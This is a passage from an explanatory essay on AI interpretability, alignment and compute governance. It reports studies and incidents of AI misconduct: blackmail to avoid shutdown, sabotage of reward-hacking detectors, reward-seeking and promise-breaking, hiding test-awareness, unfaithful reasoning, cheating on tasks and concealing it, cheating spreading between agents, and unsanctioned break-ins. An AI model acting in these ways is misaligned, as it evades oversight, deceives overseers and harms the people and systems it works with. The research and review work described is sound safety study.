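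Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a *linear probe* at detecting harmful requests unlike the training examples. A linear probe is a single weighted sum of activations, fitted to labeled examples. That December, Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on the addition network, and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. It now chooses specific safety problems and measures whether a technique helps with them.

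Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described a case that had influenced him. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often detect when researchers were testing it, so good behavior in a test might not have continued in real use. Anthropic's team reduced the activity that represented "this is a test" and checked how the model behaved. They did not need a full account of the network to do this. DeepMind's change of direction was a judgment about which research is likely to be useful, and nobody has proved that full reverse engineering is impossible.

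### New tools in 2026

The new tool with the most readable output describes a model's activations in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the tool, which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. RL rewards them when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about the activations. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test without saying so.

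This training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. A description could contain a plausible false detail and still let the other copy rebuild the activations well enough. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. Their "lens" is based on the Jacobian, a table of how much small changes in one set of numbers affect another. It revealed a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude can report what these patterns represent and change them on request, such as when asked to think about something silently. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present preliminary work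 in *Circuits Updates* on an improved lens that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But most of a model's processing takes place outside these word-linked patterns, and the model is less able to report it.

Other researchers question whether superposition is as common as the field has assumed. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarizes an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main function, while only 2% to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that is right, researchers could trace mechanisms in the network itself instead of in an imperfect replacement.

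In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, and they worked about as well as trained tools for changing a model's behavior. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, appeared to hide it instead. Testing a model only by asking it questions could easily miss this, so the finding is one of the best practical arguments for examining a model's internals.

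testingthewaters found Goodfire's work interesting but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished designs. The choice of data also matters. A neuron may have one job in all the texts that a researcher collects and another in a situation those texts do not cover. Unexpected situations are a large part of what worries safety researchers.

### What written reasoning reveals

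Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this can mislead, as Haiku's account of 36 + 59 did after its answer, so reading it can't always replace studying activations. Lindsey and colleagues examined a calculation that required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku could not work out directly. The user had said that the final answer should be 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so Haiku worked backward from 4 ÷ 5 and wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, Haiku did the calculation it described, and a wrong suggestion did not change its answer.

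In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning leaves out a cause of their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer, so they knew it was at least part of the cause. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in that of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

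These figures probably understate how useful it is to read a model's reasoning on hard problems. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may need to write out a long calculation or the plan for a complicated deception. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning. Reading the reasoning is therefore a good way to catch complicated misbehavior, though it is unreliable for catching simple biases.

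The protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This could affect both chatbots and long-running agents, since developers monitor them partly by reading what they write.

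This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey said in a December 3 statement that the team used to work mainly toward a full understanding of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That includes monitoring activations directly and investigating the causes of bad behavior, such as Claude attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions.

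### Does understanding keep up with scale?

Larger models may be easier to understand in some ways. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that were active when a model read the same paragraph in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, so a researcher who understands one feature can explain behavior in several languages. More capable models can also do some of the research. AI agents that had Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool were better than agents without it at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

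Researchers know much more about language models than they did in 2023, but they probably understand a smaller share of what the best ones can do. *Reverse engineering*, from the same online review, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on this kind of research. A trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand a good attribution graph, which covers only one prompt. Nobody has fully explained even a small language model, and two of the leading teams have stopped treating full explanation as their main goal.

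How much people need to understand a grown system depends on what they want to do with it. Mathematicians could accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from Claude without knowing how the model found it, if Lean had checked every step. A developer repairing a particular fault needs to know its cause but can ignore the rest of the network. A monitor needs only a signal that reliably accompanies bad behavior, and developers can measure the signal's error rate on known examples.

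Showing that a model has *no* dangerous hidden mechanism is much harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has one, and that a search would find such a mechanism 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance is still

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

If the search worked 99% of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. Researchers can estimate a search's success rate by hiding mechanisms in test models, but a mechanism that arises naturally in training may be harder to find than any they think to plant.

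Current judgments about safety rest largely on other evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The three METR researchers worked only from the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, a reason that weakens as models become more capable.

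## Can people control what a grown system aims at?

Developers who cannot inspect a network well enough to rule out dangerous mechanisms have to rely on training and testing to make it behave safely. *Alignment* means making an AI's aims and conduct match what its designers or users intend. An aim here is an outcome that a system's actions keep bringing about as circumstances change, whether or not the system has feelings or wishes.

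Training can affect a system's aims only through its behavior. A developer scores what the system does, and gradient descent strengthens whatever in the network led to high scores. Two systems that behave identically in training get identical scores, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. For example, a waiter who enjoys looking after guests and one who only wants tips may serve a table exactly the same way. A restaurant that judges them by their service can't tell them apart until they serve a table that has already paid.

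### A wrong score and a wrong lesson

Sometimes the score used to train a system doesn't match what its designers want, which researchers call *reward misspecification*. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it with the game's points, which a player earns by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

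A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct score, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game where a character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They rewarded the agent for getting the coin, as intended, but in training the coin was always at the right end. When they moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it ran to the end of the level and missed the coin. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level, and reaching the end was apparently easier to learn.

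A success rate can make this failure look like partial success. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent ran straight past coins that were not in its way, and its small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

Training on levels where running to the end doesn't always collect the coin fixed the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough to make an agent pursue it anywhere. If an agent that runs to the end misses even a tenth of those coins, it gets a tenth less reward than one that seeks the coin, and gradient descent can act on the difference. But the researchers knew which two aims to separate, while the developer of a language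 model would have to think of every aim that fits the training data as well as the intended one does.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues had described a more worrying version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They considered whether training might produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that itself searches for actions that achieve some objective. Its developers would then need both *outer alignment*, a score that measures what they want, and *inner alignment*, a network whose own objective matches that score. The CoinRun agent may have had only a habit of running right, but a mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective could use all of its abilities to pursue that objective in new situations. If it understood that developers would retrain it for acting badly, it might also act well in training only to avoid that. Hubinger and colleagues called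 their work "still only speculative" and accepted that inner alignment would not be a concern if mesa-optimizers were very unlikely to arise.

### Sugar substitutes and birth control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that unintended aims are almost certain. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts, like Amodei's essay, from the observation that people grow AI systems instead of building them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

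1. Training for success at hard tasks produces systems that pursue goals persistently, because persistence succeeds.
2. Training selects for results, and many different internal drives would produce the same results.
3. A more capable system has more options, so it can satisfy its drives in ways that never came up in training.
4. Few of those ways leave room for people, and a sufficiently powerful system would not need their consent.

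Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent for the second and third steps is human evolution. Natural selection favored only passing on genes, yet it gave people no general desire to do so. It gave them appetites for things like sweet food and sex, which led to surviving children in our ancestors' world. People later invented birth control and sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection favored would hardly have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a chatbot called Mink, trained to delight its users, that comes to prefer artificial conversation partners because they are easier to delight than people.

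Pope rejects evolution as a guide to AI training and thinks people are the wrong example of a trained system going wrong. Genes specify some basic rewards, such as the taste of sugar, and a brain learns what to want from what it experiences. Someone who lived 50,000 years ago never learned to want ice cream because they never tasted it, while someone alive today tastes it, enjoys it and wants more. Pope sees these as two learners with different training data, but Yudkowsky and Soares need an example of a single learner that was trained in one setting and went wrong in another. The lesson for developers, in Pope's view, is not to reward what they do not want. Evolution also differs from AI training because it could change only the genome, while gradient descent directly changes the weights that produce a model's behavior.

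Pope is right about these differences, and they make evolution much weaker evidence about AI, but the underlying problem remains. Gradient descent set the CoinRun agent's weights directly, and the reward was correct, yet the agent still learned the wrong aim. So the claim that a score does not determine an aim has experimental support that doesn't depend on evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares have much less support for the claim that the resulting drives would be alien and almost impossible to correct. The CoinRun agent's error disappeared after a modest change to its training levels. Human evolution is also a mixed precedent, since people who use birth control usually love the children they do have. A language model starts by learning to predict human writing, so its first tendencies may be familiar, whether good or bad.

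### When cheating pays

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that a model trained with a wrong score can learn more than the behavior the score rewards. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by RL on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew allowed such cheating.

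The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

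A likely explanation is that people who cheat in human writing tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, so a model that learns to cheat also picks up those other traits. The result of one remedy fits this explanation. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model cheated as much as before, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose vulnerable tasks and gave the model information on how to cheat.

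### Aiming at the grader

A model could also learn to aim at the score itself. Such a *reward-seeker* would work out what the automatic grader rewards and do that, even when the user or developer wants something else. This would be hard to notice, because a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a well-aligned model whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts according to which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each authority wanted, never how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply imitate them. For any behavior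 *f*,

gap = rate of *f* when the grader wants it and the other authority does not − rate of *f* when the preferences are reversed

The authorities need to conflict because, in early tests with documents about only one authority, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader could therefore have been trying to serve the user.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed this.

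| Stage of RL | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model had broken the promise about as often before reading any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Even when the documents said the company's leaders wanted the task finished, the model broke its promise only 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Whether it kept its word depended on what it thought would score well.

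Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later models increasingly sided with the grader over users, leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between those other authorities hardly changed, so better absorption of documents does not by itself explain the trend. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

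All the evidence of growth during training comes from a single RL run, in which the rise was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. RL may not always produce reward-seeking, but the negative result could also reflect a poor setup. Højmark and colleagues warn of this possibility when the method is tried on a new model, and they had to adjust their own documents and training many times before it worked reliably.

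### Why varied training may not help

More varied levels corrected the CoinRun agent's goal, but they may not correct a reward-seeker's. Doing what the grader rewards always earns a high score, because the grader gives the score, so no training example can separate the two. A reward-seeker and a well-aligned model both do well when the grader is right, but the reward-seeker does better when the grader is wrong.

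Variety might even make matters worse. Suppose a training run contains 10,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one kind of task, RL can reinforce a trick for that task up to 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of task, RL can reinforce a trick that works on only one kind at most 10 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that works on all of them, such as finding out what the grader rewards, up to 10,000 times.

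*Physics of RL* works this out in a simplified mathematical model. With enough variety in training, reward-seeking dominates by the end, however rare it was at the start, and the variety required follows a power law. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a more general framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, which measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers tested it on real training runs. Like the simplified model, the framework predicts that more varied training with the same compute favors strategies that work across tasks.

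Doing what the user intends also works across tasks, as long as the scores reflect what users intend. Training on varied tasks therefore favors general aims over narrow tricks, and the accuracy of the graders affects which general aim the model learns. This matters for the scaling argument because Amodei expects RL on a growing variety of tasks to make models more general, and the same training might make them seek reward across more tasks.

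### Teaching reasons

Developers can also try to teach good conduct directly. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model that learned it was about to be shut down might blackmail the engineer responsible. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used such dilemmas to compare ways of training Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime:

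| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI acts well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

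Thousands of examples of the right action had little effect, while examples that included the reasons had a large one. The last row is the most important because the advice came from ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, had to decide what to do. Training on this advice matched the best result from training on similar dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader test of conduct, so it had learned more than how to pass one test. Training directly on the dilemmas can be risky, since it may remove the behavior that testers look for without removing its cause.

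The quality of the reasons mattered too. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit its *constitution*. In that document, Askell and Carlsmith describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, starting with not undermining appropriate human oversight. The misbehavior rate was 19% without the revision and 1% with it. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later RL aimed at preventing harm.

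Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior arose because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs act in dramatic stories. The model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. This was an unintended aim, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it was a science fiction cliché rather than an alien drive. Training on better text largely corrected it.

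OpenAI has also reported success with RL that rewards traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one small open model, including improvements in areas the training had not covered. Its results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because its training data were not good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

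None of this shows that teaching reasons would prevent reward-seeking. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating. A reward-seeker might also learn from alignment training that graders like thoughtful ethical explanations, and lower scores on a test of dilemmas can't rule that out.

### How often do current models cheat?

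In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a direct comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Researchers gave the models ordinary tasks and measured how often each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

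OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large between models of the same year suggest that developers have considerable control over cheating. But even a rate of 0.8% adds up. If the risk is the same and independent on every task, the chance that an agent cheats at least once in 100 tasks is

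1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

The UK's AI Security Institute had found a less reassuring result in July. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of ability. 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates between 7.8% and 14.1% for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, each of which made 475 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. Models did not always admit to cheating when researchers asked. The two sets of tests are too different to show whether cheating declined between July and December.

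Tests of single agents may also understate the problem in large teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total that could see one another's work. Vaid told some agents that the team would accept any work that passed the visible tests, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

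These agents worked in a setting that encouraged cheating, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. The spread of cheating from one agent to others matters more than the exact rates. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof, where a proof checker could reject bad work. If a team that large worked on something no program can check, its agents might copy one agent's shortcut many times before a person noticed.

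### Why METR thought the risk was low

Frequent small misconduct does not by itself make a catastrophe likely. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong abilities that testers have missed, that the misbehavior it knows about has low expected harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's conduct is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their conduct. These sources partly depend on one another. If models behaved well whenever they detected signs of grading, both the tests and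 the record of earlier models could look reassuring.

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this argument in October and tentatively accepted the low rating, more because of the models' limited abilities than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

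Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though the company removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their reasoning is still more persuasive than a low rating alone would be, because clear cases of misconduct make it hard to attribute the low risk mainly to good aims. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs.

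METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar judgment about a different danger, AI that automates AI research. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As models improve, judgments of low risk will have to rest on good evidence about the models' aims or on strong safeguards, rather than on limited ability.

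### Does more scale make alignment easier?

Greater scale probably makes a system's aims easier to control in some ways. A larger model better understands what people mean and value, so its developers have less to explain. Claude wrote and revised the advice that improved its own conduct, and Kutasov and colleagues think newer models could do the same work in fewer steps. They also got better results with more training text. Two of the most capable models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least in Gray Swan's tests.

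But a model can learn what people want without aiming at it. The late version of o3 had learned from its documents what OpenAI's leaders wanted, and it followed the grader anyway. A model that understands people well can also understand its graders well, and may recognize when it is being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated their scenario as a test and sided with the users. The more often this happens, the less a good test result shows about how models behave outside tests.

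The effect of scale probably depends on which kind of training companies expand. More pretraining gives a model more knowledge of human values, along with more stories about villainous AIs. More RL strengthens whatever behavior the graders reward, including behavior they reward by mistake, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies expand RL. Better graders could counteract this, but they are hardest to build for work that no program can check, which people would also find hardest to supervise.

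Evidence from current models may not carry over to much larger ones. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly with small and medium-sized models and have not systematically measured how the effect changes with scale. Anthropic has since used their methods on every main model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and seen improvements, but it acknowledges as a limitation of its risk assessment that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Developers can use a scaling law for loss to partly predict what a larger model will be able to do, but they have no comparable law for what it will aim at.

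## Does dependence on compute make these systems easier to govern?

People can't yet read a model's aims from its weights, but they can count the chips in a data center. Many proposals for governing advanced AI start there. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than the other things that go into an AI system:

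- Large training runs are detectable, because they often need thousands of specialized chips in a data center that draws a lot of power.
- A government can keep chips away from someone. It is much harder to keep people from data, algorithms or finished models, which anyone can copy.
- Officials can measure computing power, and companies can report it.
- A few companies dominate several key steps in making AI chips.

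With this control, a government could see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom.

### How much compute is enough to notice?

The argument applies only to systems that need a lot of compute. At about 10²² FLOP and 1.1 kilowatts per H100 chip over nine months, different runs would be roughly this conspicuous:

| Training run | FLOP | H100-equivalents for nine months | Power |
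|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime of brain activity | 10²⁴ | 100 | 0.1 megawatts |
| The EU's threshold for extra rules | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| Roughly the largest run of 2026 | 10²⁷ | 100,000 | 110 megawatts |
| The largest run of 2030, if growth stays fivefold | 6 × 10²⁹ | 60 million | 67,000 megawatts |

If AGI takes as much compute as the last row lists, only a few organizations could build it, and their data centers would be impossible to hide. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm might need no more than the amount in the first row, a small company could rent the chips, and the project would use about as much power as 110 American homes, so inspectors would have little chance of finding it.

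Even if the first AGI takes a vast amount of compute, later ones would take less. Suppose the first one needs 10²⁹ FLOP and algorithms keep improving threefold a year. Five years later, the same result would take 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than the largest run of 2026. Control over chips would then give governments a few years with only a handful of developers to deal with.

### The European threshold

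A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. With the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights passes the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer chooses both numbers before training begins. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that it can therefore apply before there is a model to test.

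The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting a systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities do not present one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft, according to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the risks include loss of human control.

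These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix or withdraw it, according to a Chinese news report by Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

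Any count of models above the threshold is an estimate. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by mid-2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass it within months, so the total is probably at least 50. The unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

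### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

The threshold reflects the technology of 2023, when a run of 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the largest in the world. If algorithms improve threefold a year, matching the abilities of such a model three years later takes only

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

That is slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 and far below the threshold. Chips also do about 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the cost of a run falls about 4.5-fold a year. A run that cost $50 million in 2023 would cost about $560,000 in 2026.

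Meanwhile, the largest runs keep growing. The next table compares the compute needed to match a 2023 model at the threshold with a tenth of the largest run, a plausible cutoff for a regulator who cares only about the most advanced systems. It assumes fivefold yearly growth in the largest run:

| Year | Compute to match the 2023 model | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
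| 2027 | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 2030 | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A threshold that stays at 10²⁵ FLOP misses new models that are as capable as the ones it was intended to cover, and it covers more and more models that are nowhere near the most advanced. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models it covers would grow from about 30 by the start of 2027 to over 200 by 2030, with a range from 61 to 528 depending on investment.

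The first column is less certain, because Gundlach and colleagues found smaller algorithmic gains at small scale. If those gains are only 1.5-fold a year, matching the 2023 model in 2026 would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

### Compute that the threshold misses

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) names two other developments that undermine compute thresholds. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

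The AI Act counts all computation meant to improve a model before release, including reinforcement learning (RL), but RL compute is harder to add up than pretraining compute. Pretraining is usually one planned run, while RL can go on for months across many machines, some of which only generate attempts that others use to train the model.

Compute that a model uses to answer questions doesn't count at all. Take the 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and suppose each wrote 50 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion weights. They would have used

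10⁴ agents × 50 tokens/s × (3.2 × 10⁵ s) × (2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token) ≈ 3 × 10²² FLOP

On these assumptions, solving a famous open problem took 0.3% of the compute that triggers the EU's extra rules. A law based only on training would apply the same rules to a company that runs one copy of a model as to one that runs 10,000.

Control over chips works best before a developer publishes a model's weights. Once people have downloaded the weights, a government cannot recall them, and running the model takes few chips. One agent in the example needs about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a hundredth of what an H100 can do, although storing the weights may take several chips. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

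### Moving the threshold or testing the model

Regulators could update the compute threshold. Experts and EU governments have urged this, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to it, according to Bertuzzi. Regulators would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. Raising it would keep the number of regulated models manageable and focus attention on the most advanced. Lowering it would keep the rules covering models with a given level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but within a few years the rules would apply to universities and small companies.

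Testing abilities directly avoids this choice. The EU's research arm has studied safety benchmarks and a model's number of users as additional criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But a model can be tested only after at least some of its training, and tests can understate what it can do. It is probably best to use compute to decide which models to test carefully, and the test results to decide what happens next. The AI Act allows this because it treats the compute threshold only as a presumption.

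Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety plans and incident reports for the most advanced AI. California's law, as passed in 2025, combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a test of company size, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer can't avoid a size test by training a more efficient model, but the test misses small companies with dangerous models.

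None of these rules guarantees that officials learn of a problem in time. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

### Proposals to slow down

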